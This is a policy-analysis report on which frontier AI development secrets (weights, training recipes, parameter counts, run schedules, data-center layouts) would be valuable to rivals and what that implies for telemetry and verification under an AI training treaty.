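# Which AI Development Details Are Worth Keeping Secret, and What That Means for Treaty Monitoring

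## What AI developers keep secret and how to judge what a secret is worth

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A handful of companies, mostly American or Chinese, train these models in data centers full of specialised chips. The companies disclose some details in papers and product announcements but keep others secret, including how large the models are, when the next one will finish training, what text it was trained on, and which techniques made the training work.

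A treaty that limited the training of such models would reduce that secrecy, because each state would want evidence that the others were complying. One source of evidence is telemetry, meaning measurements sent from a facility to someone outside it, such as readings from power meters and network sensors in a state's AI data centers. The host state, where the sensors are installed, can object that the inspecting party (the state or body that reads the measurements) is a rival or will share them with one, and that rivals would learn valuable secrets.

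The strength of the objection depends on which secrets the measurements could reveal and what those secrets are worth. An AI secret can be a file of model weights that anyone with enough chips can run, an idea that can be stated in one sentence, or the end date of a training run. A rival would pay very different amounts for these three.

### The stages of making a model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, names compute, algorithms and data as three inputs that drive AI progress. Developers combine them in stages, from buying chips to serving users, and each stage produces its own secrets. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), published in July by the American research organization RAND, lists examples of know-how from most of these stages. Nearly all of these examples are now public.

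To train a model, a developer buys or rents thousands of AI chips and connects them into a cluster. The cluster layout is the number of chips at a site, where they are, how they are connected, and how they get power and cooling. Training work is measured in FLOPs, each of which is one arithmetic operation, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOPs used to train it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, and training compute for the most compute-hungry models has grown about fivefold a year. The developer also sets a run schedule, which covers when a training run starts, pauses, restarts and ends, and how many chips it uses. Knowing that a run will end in March would not help a rival build a better model, but the rival could use the date to time a product launch or, in a worse case, an attack.

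Developers may also keep their training data secret. They gather text, code, images and much else, and training sets have grown from billions to trillions of data points. Their methods for filtering out junk, removing duplicates, choosing the mix of data, and generating artificial examples where natural ones are scarce may be secret too.

In pretraining, the first and usually longest training stage, the model learns to predict this data one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Training stores what the model learns in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. The parameter count is the number of weights. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only some of their internal parts, so processing a token uses only a fraction of the weights, called the active parameters. Two models with the same parameter count can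 therefore differ a good deal in what they cost to run.

Producing good weights takes a training recipe, which consists of the architecture, the settings, the order of steps and the fixes that make a run succeed. Some parts of the recipe are large ideas, such as the "Chinchilla" result of 2022, which showed that developers had been building models too big and training them on too little data for a given compute budget. Others are small, such as gradient clipping, which caps the size of any single adjustment to keep the run stable.

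A pretrained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training turns it into a useful one through fine-tuning on worked examples and through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, receives scores, and learns to favor whatever scored well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores reflect which answers people preferred. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that such methods typically cost little relative to the gain they bring.

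Deployment means running the finished model for users, and the secrets here are mostly ways to save money, such as storing the weights in fewer bits or managing chip memory so that one machine can serve more people. Deployment also exposes the model, because anyone who can query it can train another model on its answers, which is called distillation. Some developers go further and release an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download. This reveals the weights and the architecture, while the data and most of the recipe stay private.

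### Stolen weights and stolen insights

The RAND report mainly distinguishes weights from algorithmic insights, which it defines as the techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. This definition excludes weights, compute and raw datasets, which a spy might also want, but includes new methods of curating data. It also excludes public knowledge, unless someone has built it into a proprietary implementation.

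A thief who steals the weights of a frontier model can run and adapt it immediately, without doing any research. Stealing an insight doesn't provide a working model, but it gives the thief what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call "a generative advantage", because the thief can apply the insight to one model after another and fit it to their own hardware. In their example, an adversary who had obtained the core techniques of RLHF before publication could have made every language model it trained from then on markedly more usable. They therefore consider certain insights more valuable, in some respects, than any single model.

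Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?*, an informal post that Banerjee calls hastily written, considers the same distinction from the thief's side and concludes that stolen weights are worth fairly little. They reveal the architecture but little else about how to build the next model. A thief who tried to sell access would struggle to undercut the original developer, which has more chips and better economies of scale. And if open-weight models trail the frontier by only a couple of months, the thief gains only the stolen model's advantage over them. Banerjee makes an exception for unreleased models, especially one that speeds up AI research, because a lagging country could immediately use it for its own research. The argument is quick but mostly sound, though the step about open-weight models holds only while the gap stays that small.

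A stolen recipe is useful only to someone with the compute, data and engineers to carry it out. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that a thief without those could still sell it to someone who has them, or use it to close one particular gap. They cite the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of how much a developer with the right know-how can do on limited hardware. According to public accounts, its V3 and R1 models came close to leading American ones on several benchmarks with about a tenth of the compute and budget. But its reported figure of $5.6 million covered only the final training run, and analysts put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

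DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has since described a chip shortage that limits how much stolen know-how could help the company. According to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss just made the case for export controls*, he told investors, in remarks that leaked in July 2026, that he needed 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips to train a frontier model and that Huawei could supply 16,000. If DeepSeek stole a technique that halved the compute required, it would, on a simple reckoning, still need 100,000 chips, about six times what Huawei could supply. DeepSeek could run fewer chips for longer or combine several techniques, but that one secret would not have removed the shortage. Liang was seeking investment and had some reason to blame his supplier, but salesmanship alone probably doesn't explain a gap that large.

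### The properties of an insight

Some insights leak much more easily than others. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sort them by six properties, four of which affect security. *Size* is how much information the insight contains. A prompt format fits into a few sentences, while a full training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines of code, which is harder to steal. *Access* is how many people need the insight to do their jobs. *Medium* is where it is stored, whether in code, documents, slides, the weights or somebody's head. *Observability* is how much an outsider can infer from the model's behavior or other external signals. Some training tricks leave no visible trace, but the idea of a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, was obvious to competitors as soon as users could see it.

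The other two properties affect what a thief gains. *Transferability* is how well an insight carries over to other models, chips and tasks. *Shelf life* is how long it remains useful. It can end when a better technique replaces the insight or someone else discovers it independently. The RAND team says that some innovations give an advantage for weeks and others perhaps for years.

The RAND team found no strong correlation between a secret's value and its size, so the most valuable secrets are not necessarily the bulky ones that are easiest to guard. The attention mechanism, a central part of the transformer architecture used in today's language models, is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. Most insights also exist in several forms at once. A recipe may be in a code repository, an internal memo and the memories of the people who wrote it, and a thief needs only one of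 these. Many of the 44 theft routes in the RAND catalogue therefore involve people and no hacking.

The team declines to put a value on any particular insight and leaves each organization to decide which of its secrets are sensitive. One of its invented scenarios, about a careless employee, mentions a recipe worth hundreds of millions of dollars in saved compute, but no calculation supports the figure. Leaving out such estimates is reasonable in a guide for security staff, but treaty negotiators need a way to value secrets, because if a host may refuse sensors over what would leak, somebody has to judge how bad the leak would be.

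### What a secret is worth to a rival

The damage when a rival learns a developer's secret depends on how much the secret helps, how long it helps before the rival would have found it anyway or something better replaced it, whether the rival can use it, and what the rival uses it for. A rival can use a secret for copying (building the same thing), planning (foreseeing the developer's moves) or targeting (attacking or sabotaging the developer's facilities).

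Copying value lends itself to arithmetic. Researchers describe many techniques by their compute multiplier, the factor by which a technique cuts the compute needed to reach a given performance. They also estimate how fast the field as a whole improves, as the factor by which the required compute falls each year. Call the multiplier *m* and the yearly gain *g*. After *t* years of ordinary progress, efficiency has improved by *g* to the power *t*. Setting that equal to *m* and solving for *t* shows how much ordinary progress the technique stands in for:

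months of progress = 12 × ln(*m*) / ln(*g*)

A technique that halves the compute needed has a multiplier of 2. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the technique is worth about 7.6 months. If it improves sixfold, the technique is worth 4.6 months. Any one technique is worth less when the field moves faster, because a rival's other improvements make up for its absence sooner. A technique that saves a tenth of the compute is worth about five weeks at the threefold rate and three at the sixfold rate. The multipliers of independent techniques multiply, so their values in months add. Ten such techniques that each save a tenth would be worth nearly a year at the threefold rate, which makes a whole recipe much more valuable than any single technique in it. Real techniques overlap and interfere, so this sum overstates their combined value. All these figures illustrate the method and don't measure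 an actual theft.

Shelf life then caps the result. Suppose the rival steals the halving technique in January but would have learned it in May from a paper, a new employee or its own experiments. The theft gains it at most four months, even where the formula gives 7.6, because it could have done in May whatever the theft let it do in January. Where the formula gives less than four months, the smaller number is the better guide, since a rival without the technique is never further behind than that. The rival keeps any model it trains during those four months, but without the theft it would have had an equal one four months later.

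The formula treats every month as worth the same, which some people think is a mistake. If AI systems come to do much of the work of AI research, a short head start might widen by itself. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) modelled that kind of feedback loop with a fixed stock of chips and researchers, and found that progress accelerated without limit in 49 percent of simulated cases. Tadepalli cautions that this share is not a probability, because the simulations use input ranges chosen to span the published evidence. Anyone who takes such a loop seriously should value early months more than the formula does, especially when the thief already has the chips to exploit them.

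The formula leaves out a secret's value for planning and targeting. Knowing when a competitor's run will end has a multiplier of one and so is worth zero months of progress, but it may be useful to a ministry deciding when to announce a policy, or to a saboteur. The value of such secrets depends on which decisions a rival would change after learning them. The ability to use the secret also matters differently here, because acting on a date takes no chips.

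### How fast efficiency improves

The yearly gain is the least certain input to the formula. *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), by Anson Ho of the research institute Epoch AI, surveys estimates whose intervals together run from about 1.1x to 300x a year. Ho's own best guess, covering all training including post-training, is around 10x, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2x and 50x. He adds that this guess could easily change. A technique that halves compute is worth twelve months if the yearly gain is 2x, but only about two months if it is 50x.

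The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) studied a public contest in which volunteers train a small language model to a set accuracy as fast as they can on eight chips. The contest fixes the data and model size, so it isolates algorithmic tricks, which gave about 1.6x a year. Adding rough figures for better data raised the rate to 2.2x. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) used the falling price of running open-weight models and got about 3x after dividing out cheaper hardware. Tadepalli pooled four earlier estimates, with half the weight on the cost of running models and half on training, and got the equivalent of 2.5x, within a range of about 1.5x to 7.5x.

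Higher figures come from comparing the training compute of models that reach similar scores. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) obtained 6x with their main statistical method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about 4x in 2025, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists his figure with two other estimates of similar size. The highest figure is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization. It tracks the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute so far.

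| Estimate | What it tracks | Yearly gain | Worth of a technique that halves compute (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | One small model, fixed data | 1.6x | about 18 months |
| Tadepalli | Pool of four estimates, half on running costs | 2.5x | 9 months |
| *The Price of Progress* | Running costs of open-weight models | 3x | 7.6 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Training compute against benchmark scores | 6x | 4.6 months |
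| Epoch AI (Ho's best guess) | All training, including post-training | 10x | 3.6 months |
| MIRI | Least compute to match a known capability | 60x | 2 months |

For espionage, the choice among these rates depends partly on who the thief is. A company level with the leaders would have to do original research to make up for a missing technique, so the rates for the whole field suit it best. A follower can also imitate what others have shown to be possible, so the faster catch-up rates come closer to describing its position. Under those rates, stolen techniques appear less valuable, because the follower would soon have closed the gap anyway.

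The comparisons between models have a further problem. In one of his papers, Ho assumed that at any given time every developer's software is equally good, which he now calls clearly false. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could bias the estimates a long way in either direction, and might make the growth rate in Ho's paper as much as nine times too high. The assumption also ignores the differences between developers' software, which are what a spy would be after.

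The formula also assumes that a technique's multiplier is the same for everybody. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) give good reason to doubt this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They retrained older and newer designs at several sizes and compared the transformer with the LSTM, the older type of network it replaced. The transformer's advantage grew from 6.3x at 10^15 FLOP to 26x at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives more than 20,000x. That is about five orders of magnitude beyond the largest experiments, so the figure deserves little trust, but it is clear enough that the advantage grows with compute. At 2023 compute levels, the switch to the transformer alone accounted for 72 percent of the measured gain on a logarithmic scale.

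If the best techniques help more at larger scale, the same secret is worth more to a rival with a large cluster than to one with a small cluster. Other techniques work less well at larger scale. Gundlach's contest produced tricks that its founder does not expect to work on larger models, and Ho quotes an OpenAI researcher as saying that many ideas look good at small scale and disappoint at large scale. A thief may therefore gain as much from learning which ideas worked in a large training run as from the ideas themselves, because finding that out independently requires such a run.

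Ho suspects that much of the measured gain, perhaps most of it, came from better training data rather than better algorithms. Gundlach leans toward the view that it came from how developers used their data, training on more of it, in the right amount for the model's size, without many repeat passes. If Ho is right, a dataset might be among the most valuable things a developer owns, yet RAND's definition of an insight would leave it out. A fair accounting of secrets has to include datasets as well as insights.

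This uncertainty doesn't change the cap on how much time a theft can save. If the rival would have learned a technique in four months anyway, stealing it saves at most four months, whether the yearly gain is 1.6x or 60x. A state that wants to show serious harm from a leak is therefore better off with evidence about how long such secrets usually last than with a more precise estimate of the yearly gain.

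### The legal test

National Law Review's *AI May Be the Missing Link to Your Company's Trade Secret Theft*, by a business and intellectual property attorney, sets out the American legal test for a trade secret. The test is common to the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 and the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, which most states have adopted in some version. Information qualifies if it has actual or potential economic value because others do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means, and if its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret. Tishler (2026), *Who Owns An AI-generated Trade Secret?*, notes that a dataset can qualify as well as an algorithm, so the legal category is wider than RAND's.

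The legal test for a trade secret is a threshold, so a technique qualifies whether it would save a rival a week or a year, and whether or not the rival has enough chips to use it. Courts consider the size of the harm only later, when they work out damages. The test also doesn't fit secrets that matter because they would help someone target an attack. The position of a cooling plant may matter a great deal to a saboteur but have no economic value to a competitor, and anyone who can see the plant from the road can learn its position by proper means. A host state can therefore show that sensors would expose its companies' trade secrets without showing that the leak would do much damage, and a leak can be dangerous even if it involves no trade secret.

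Proving that a rival used a secret is harder still. A US judge dismissed the trade-secret claims of Elon Musk's company xAI against OpenAI because xAI had not pleaded facts connecting OpenAI's own conduct to the alleged misappropriation by former xAI employees. Mondaq's *The Black Box Problem In AI Trade Secret Litigation* indicates that, had the case continued, xAI would have had to show that a particular stolen file or method shaped a model whose own builders cannot fully explain how it works. A state that blamed an inspector's sensor for a rival's sudden progress would face the same difficulty, and the rival might instead have made that progress by hiring the right person.

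## Parameter counts, training compute and run schedules

Until about 2022, developers routinely published the parameter counts of their largest models, but most developers of closed models now withhold them. A parameter count would give a rival little help, because it mostly follows from how much compute the developer had available, and a rival already knows how much it has itself.

### The size a budget buys

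Pretraining compute is roughly

C = 6 × N × D

where C is the number of FLOPs, N is the parameter count and D is the number of tokens the model reads in training. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, arrived at the 6 by counting operations. To predict the next token, the model multiplies each weight by an input and adds the product to a running total, which makes about two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about four more.

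A developer usually knows C first. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, observe that a team often knows in advance how many chips it has and how long it wants to use them. For example, a cluster that sustains 10^19 FLOP a second for 116 days performs about 10^26 FLOP. With C fixed, a larger model must train on less data, as *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out, so doubling the parameters halves the number of training tokens.

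Hoffmann and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, trained more than 400 models to find the best split. In one set of experiments they fixed nine compute budgets, varied the model size within each, and measured the loss, which is a score of how badly a model predicts text. For every budget, models that were too small and models that were too large both did worse than one in between. The best size and the best number of tokens grew in step as the budget rose, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Putting D = 20N into the formula gives

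N = √(C / 120)

DeepMind had already used 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP to train Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. For that much compute, the rule gives about 69 billion parameters. DeepMind then used the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that beat Gopher on nearly every task.

A capable rival could have found this rule on its own, because none of the nine compute budgets exceeded 3 × 10^21 FLOP, about half a percent of what it took to train Gopher. Buck and Anders write in *How useful is the information you get*, a blog post about what AI company insiders know, that people at OpenAI and Anthropic had the result before DeepMind published it.

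The penalty for a slightly wrong size is also small. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) gives a formula, fitted to DeepMind's results, in which training on 10 or 40 tokens per parameter instead of the optimal 20 raises the loss by about 0.3 percent. Choosing a model twice the best size with the same compute leaves only 5 tokens per parameter and raises the loss by about 1.1 percent. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls with roughly the 0.05 power of compute, so about a quarter more compute would make up the difference. Ordinary progress saves that much compute in about ten weeks if efficiency improves threefold a year, or about six weeks if it improves sixfold. This estimate is rough because it combines two fits from different years. It suggests that knowing the right size would save about six to ten weeks for a rival that would otherwise be off by a factor of two, but a few small test runs should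 prevent an error that large.

### Departures from the 2022 rule

DeepMind's ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter has held up fairly well as a way to get the lowest loss from a given pretraining budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) refitted the data under three ways of counting parameters and got about 20 each time. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, cites a finding that the best ratio is lower when the training data is better.

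Developers now also consider the cost of running a model. Training is a one-off expense, but a smaller model saves money on every answer, so a developer that expects many users trains a small model for far longer than the rule advises. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 8B on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). By the formula, that took about 7.3 × 10^23 FLOP, about a quarter more than DeepMind used to train Chinchilla, a model nearly nine times larger.

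Mixture-of-experts models depart from the rule in another way, because each token uses only some of the weights. N in the formula therefore has to be the number of active parameters, so the budget limits active parameters and tokens but not total parameters. The open-weight test models in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) include one from Alibaba with 397 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active, and one from Baidu with 300 billion, of which 47 billion are active. Adding inactive parameters does help, since *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) found that the total is a better predictor than the active count of how many obscure facts a mixture-of-experts model knows.

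A rival therefore can't work out the ideal parameter count from its training budget as directly as it could in 2022. It also needs information, mostly about itself, such as how good its data is, how many users it expects and how much memory its chips have. Another developer's parameter count reflects that developer's users and chips, so copying it could easily be a mistake.

For the same reason, an outsider can learn only a limited amount about a model's size from its training compute. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives a formula for calculating a cluster's power draw from its chips, so an observer could work backwards from a power reading to a rough chip count and then to compute. But the same compute is consistent with model sizes almost ten times apart, depending on whether the developer chose 20 or 1,900 tokens per parameter.

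### How sizes have become known

The clearest case of rivals acting on published model sizes comes from the years when everybody published them. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Other developers then built models with up to 530 billion parameters, but trained most of them on about the same number of tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues trace this to GPT-3's training setup and to Kaplan's earlier advice to use most of any extra compute to make models larger. These developers had the exact figures, and following them produced models that were too large and trained on too little text.

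In 2023 the leading companies stopped publishing the sizes of their models. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) quotes the GPT-4 report, in which OpenAI cites competition and safety as reasons for withholding the model's size, hardware and training compute. Within months of that report, newsletters and the press were reporting that GPT-4 was a mixture-of-experts model with about 1.8 trillion parameters, which OpenAI did not confirm. Researchers had already described mixture-of-experts models with more than a trillion parameters in 2021, but rivals could now learn that OpenAI had probably committed its main product to the design and that it had worked.

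Many developers have since adopted the design, including the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. The reports may have encouraged them, but the steady accumulation of public papers could also explain the timing. There is no sign that anyone copied the number. The sixteen open-weight mixture-of-experts models in Nikolić's tests have between 80 billion and 1 trillion parameters.

In 2024 two teams showed that a model's public interface could reveal its hidden dimension, or width, which is how many numbers the model uses internally to represent each token. Carlini and colleagues recovered the widths of two older OpenAI models, 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage, for under $20. They also recovered the width of gpt-3.5-turbo, then in wide use, but did not publish it. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, estimated it at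 about 4,096.

A model's width alone doesn't determine its parameter count. In the standard design that Kaplan and colleagues describe, the parameter count is about 12 times the number of layers times the square of the width. At a width of 4,096, a 32-layer model would have about 6 billion parameters and an 80-layer model about 16 billion. OpenAI and Google responded to the attack by changing their interfaces to block it or make it more expensive, but it is hard to point to anything a competitor did with the numbers.

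Those changes did not stop the leak completely. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimated the parameter counts of open-weight test models under restrictions like today's. For models above 3 billion parameters, the estimates were within about 53 percent on average. The method needs more than 200 billion tokens of queries for models with billions of parameters.

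Cheaper estimates rely on what a model has memorized. Li asked models of known size 1,400 obscure factual questions, fitted a line relating accuracy to parameter count, and used it to estimate the sizes of closed models. Nikolić tested how well models continue famous texts such as *Alice in Wonderland* and derived minimum sizes. Their results for four closed models that both studied are as follows.

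| Closed model | Minimum size (Nikolić) | Best estimate (Li) | Li's 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 433 billion | 1.6 trillion | 503 billion to 5.1 trillion |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 405 billion | 766 billion | 240 billion to 2.5 trillion |
| GPT-5.4 | 111 billion | 1.1 trillion | 334 billion to 3.4 trillion |
| GPT-4.1 | 111 billion | 2.2 trillion | 677 billion to 6.9 trillion |

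Both methods are crude. Nikolić's minimum for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro is 111 billion parameters, but the model has 1 trillion. Li's estimate for Claude Opus 4.8 is 236 billion, far below the figure for Opus 4.6, and Li attributes the drop to the newer model refusing more questions. An outsider can generally estimate a closed model's size to within a factor of about three.

Executives sometimes announce parameter counts themselves. Elon Musk said in late 2025 that xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 had about 3 trillion parameters and that Grok 5, then unreleased, would have 6 trillion. His figure for the older models fits Li's range, which for Grok 4 is 619 billion to 6.3 trillion. Executives like to boast, so such claims call for some caution, but Musk evidently thought publicity was worth more than keeping the size of his next model secret.

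Anyone can count the parameters in an open-weight model's released files. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 has 1 trillion, Z.ai's GLM-5 has 744 billion and DeepSeek's V3.1 has about 670 billion. Being able to run and adapt these models is worth much more to rivals than knowing their parameter counts.

### The case for keeping size secret

The best commercial argument for secrecy is that a parameter count helps outsiders estimate the cost of serving users. Nikolić points out that the count tightly bounds the compute and memory needed to run a model, which in turn drive its price and speed. A competitor could compare the estimated cost of each answer with its price to work out the developer's margin. It could then better judge how far it could cut its own prices before the developer would have to sell at a loss to match them. Customers could use the same figure to bargain.

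The argument is sound, but an exact parameter count reveals less than it seems to. Analysts already work in the other direction, inferring a model's size from its price and speed. Li estimates that this method is uncertain by a factor of two or more, because the result depends on the developer's chips, how many requests it processes together and its serving software. A competitor who knew the exact parameter count would face the same unknowns when estimating the serving cost, and so would still be unsure of the margin. For a mixture-of-experts model, the competitor would need the active parameter count as well as the total.

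DeepSeek and Moonshot both sell access to models whose exact size is public, which partially tests whether disclosing size hurts a developer. Both have stayed in business, although a company with higher profit margins has more reason to keep its models' sizes secret. Disclosure would still hurt a closed developer until its next model replaced the current one.

A model's size could also reveal an expensive mistake. If a developer trained a very large model and the result disappointed, a rival that knew both facts might cancel a similar run and save the cost. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 comes closest to a public example. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) applied C = 6ND to 809 models and compared their compute with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions. GPT-4.5 had the top score among models from the last part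 of the sample, mid-2024 to early 2025. But its compute efficiency ranked lower among OpenAI's models than that of Llama 2 70B, the leader in the first part of the sample, ranked among Meta's.

This is a better reason for secrecy than the one about margins, because the possible saving is so large. But it is unclear what a rival should have concluded. Mertens and colleagues also found that, among models from the same developer, those at the 90th percentile turned compute into benchmark scores 41 times more efficiently than those at the 10th. A rival therefore couldn't tell from the parameter count whether a disappointing model was too large or had poor data, a flawed recipe or hasty post-training.

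Larger models may well have remained worthwhile after GPT-4.5, though the natural conclusion was that they had not. Li estimates that GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 have about 1.1 trillion parameters each and that GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion, and interprets the last figure as a real increase in scale. The estimates are uncertain (GPT-5.5 could have anywhere from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion), but a rival that gave up on large models after GPT-4.5 would have reason to regret it.

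Once a disappointing model is on sale, its price, speed and scores reveal much of what its developer might want to hide. Secrecy is worth most before release, or if the developer cancels the release, when it would want to hide the training run itself.

### What a run schedule reveals

Someone who knows when a training run started and how many chips it uses can forecast when it will end by guessing its compute budget. If the run continues well past that date, the budget was probably larger than guessed. The end date also suggests when a new model might appear, after post-training and safety tests.

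Interruptions are harder to interpret. A run that pauses for a few hours and then resumes probably had a hardware failure. A run that stops after three weeks and starts again from the beginning may have failed, or it may have been a planned trial. A rival with only the dates would have to guess, and would guess better if it knew how the developer usually works.

A full schedule also shows how a developer divides its chips between its largest runs and the many smaller experiments that precede them. This split probably stays informative longer than anything else in the schedule, because it reflects how the company does research and is likely to change slowly. Outsiders seldom see it, since a headline cost such as DeepSeek's $5.6 million leaves out the experiments.

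All of this is useful only for planning, and only until the launch, when everybody has the information. A competitor that expected a rival to launch in May might bring forward its own launch, delay a price rise or hold back an announcement that would look weak by comparison.

The length of that window has varied. According to Buck and Anders, OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it in March 2023, and kept o1, its first reasoning model, secret for about ten months before releasing it in September 2024. They think companies now release models fairly quickly after training and testing, because competition leaves them less time to hold back a model when they are ahead. They note that Anthropic published test results for its Mythos model a month after it began using the model internally, but did not release the model. They give no dates for other recent models,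 so the shorter gap is a well-informed impression, not a measured trend. If they are right, advance knowledge of when a run would end, which gave up to seven months' notice in 2022, might give a month or two today.

Buck, who works outside the companies but often talks to their staff, also guesses that all of an insider's private information is worth as much to a safety researcher as knowing what outsiders will know 2.5 months from now. Company staff he asked gave a similar median figure. A competitor would care more about training techniques than he does, so the figure does not carry over directly. But it covers everything an employee might learn, and dates are a small part of that. Buck says he would have liked to know during those seven months how much more intelligent GPT-4 was, which he couldn't have learned from a schedule.

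After release, outsiders can reconstruct some of the schedule from the models. Two models that make the same mistake about an obscure fact probably share weights, and Li uses this to judge which releases came from new training runs. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro gave the same wrong answer on 56 percent of the hard questions that both got wrong, whereas the typical figure for models from different companies is zero. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, each version shared fewer than 10 percent of its mistakes with the one before, which suggests a new run or a heavily changed model each time. The samples are small (11 to 48 questions for those versions), so Li treats the results as suggestive.

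### Unreleased models

A schedule would reveal the most about a model that the developer never sells. Without a launch, the secret has no natural end date, and outsiders can't make any of the estimates above because they have no interface to query. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) cites an OpenAI model that performed at gold-medal level on a leading mathematics competition and that OpenAI planned to hold back for months. It argues that companies will keep more models internal as those models become better at research, since selling access would give competitors the same help. Buck and Anders expect something similar if one company gets so far ahead that it no longer needs to release its best work to stay competitive.

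In that situation, the end of a long run with no product to follow would be a clue that a stronger model exists. The clue is ambiguous, because the run may have failed or the developer may be using the model to train a smaller one. Its strength also depends on how long companies normally wait before releasing a model. Silence meant little when a seven-month wait was ordinary, but if most models now appear within a month or two, a rival might start to wonder by the third month.

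The stakes are higher here than for an ordinary launch, as Banerjee's exception for unreleased models suggests. AI Frontiers argues that a follower trying to reach the frontier would need to steal an internal model fresh from training. A thief who knew a run's end date would know when there was something worth taking. The date could also help a saboteur, who would do the most damage by corrupting a model before the developer used it to help build its successors. Either would still need a way into the developer's systems.

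A treaty on training would exist partly to find large training runs, so inspectors would most need to see the schedules that host states would most want to hide. The treaty could limit who receives the dates, or how soon, but it could not let a host conceal that a large run took place.

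## Cluster layouts and the software that runs them

Run schedules go out of date within months, but the site where a run takes place lasts for years, and much of it is visible from above. "Cluster layout" can mean the site, including its buildings, substations and cooling equipment, or the internal design, meaning how the chips sit in racks and how the racks connect. Some people also use it for the software that keeps many thousands of chips working on one job. Outsiders can estimate a site's capacity fairly well, and chip makers publish a good deal of the internal design, but the software is much harder to learn about.

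### Estimating a site's capacity from outside

Large AI data centers are usually easy to find, because companies like to announce them and building them requires planning applications and power contracts. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests several ways to find unannounced sites without the host state's permission. Commercial satellites can photograph objects less than a meter across, including specialized cooling units. Infrared cameras can detect the chips' heat, which is hard to mask. Customs records may show a surge of chip imports that no known site explains.

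The next step is to estimate how much electricity the site can use. A power contract may give the figure. If it doesn't, an analyst can count the cooling units in an image and multiply by the heat each can remove, because nearly all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat. The analyst can check the estimate against permits for backup generators, though an operator may back up only part of a site.

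The analyst can then convert power into chips. Epoch AI uses this formula for a cluster's peak demand:

power = power per chip × number of chips × 1.82 × PUE

Power per chip is the maker's thermal design power, roughly the heat a chip gives off under full load. The factor of 1.82 accounts for the other processors, switches and storage. Epoch AI derived it from Nvidia's published specifications for a server built around its H100 chip. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is the whole site's power divided by the power of its computing equipment, so it mainly accounts for cooling. Specialised AI data centers in the United States averaged a PUE of 1.14 in 2023, compared with 1.43 for all data centers.

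xAI's Colossus site in Memphis was the largest known AI cluster in March 2025, with about 200,000 Nvidia chips of 700 watts each. The chips alone would draw 140 megawatts. Multiplying by 1.82 gives 255 megawatts for all the computing equipment, and multiplying that by 1.14 gives 290 megawatts for the whole site. Epoch AI's 2025 survey of AI supercomputers listed about 300 megawatts, but it used the same formula, so its figure doesn't independently confirm this estimate.

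An outsider who knew only the site's 300 megawatts could estimate that it could power about 207,000 such chips with a PUE of 1.14, or about 165,000 with a PUE of 1.43. If 200,000 chips worked on one run, each sustaining a third of its top speed of roughly 10^15 FLOP a second, they would complete 10^26 FLOP in about 17 days. From this, a treaty body could conclude that the site could host one of the world's larger training runs.

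Mistaking the type of chip would cause a larger error. Epoch AI couldn't find the thermal design power of some Chinese chips or of Google's in-house TPU v5p chip. When it knows a site's power but not its chips, it sometimes estimates computing speed from the efficiency of the chips it considers most likely. For sites planned for several years from now, it assumes that computation per watt improves by 26 percent a year. At that rate, an analyst who misjudged the chips' age by two years would get the site's computing speed wrong by about 60 percent. Epoch AI explains such guesses in its notes and lowers the entry's certainty rating when it sees reason to.

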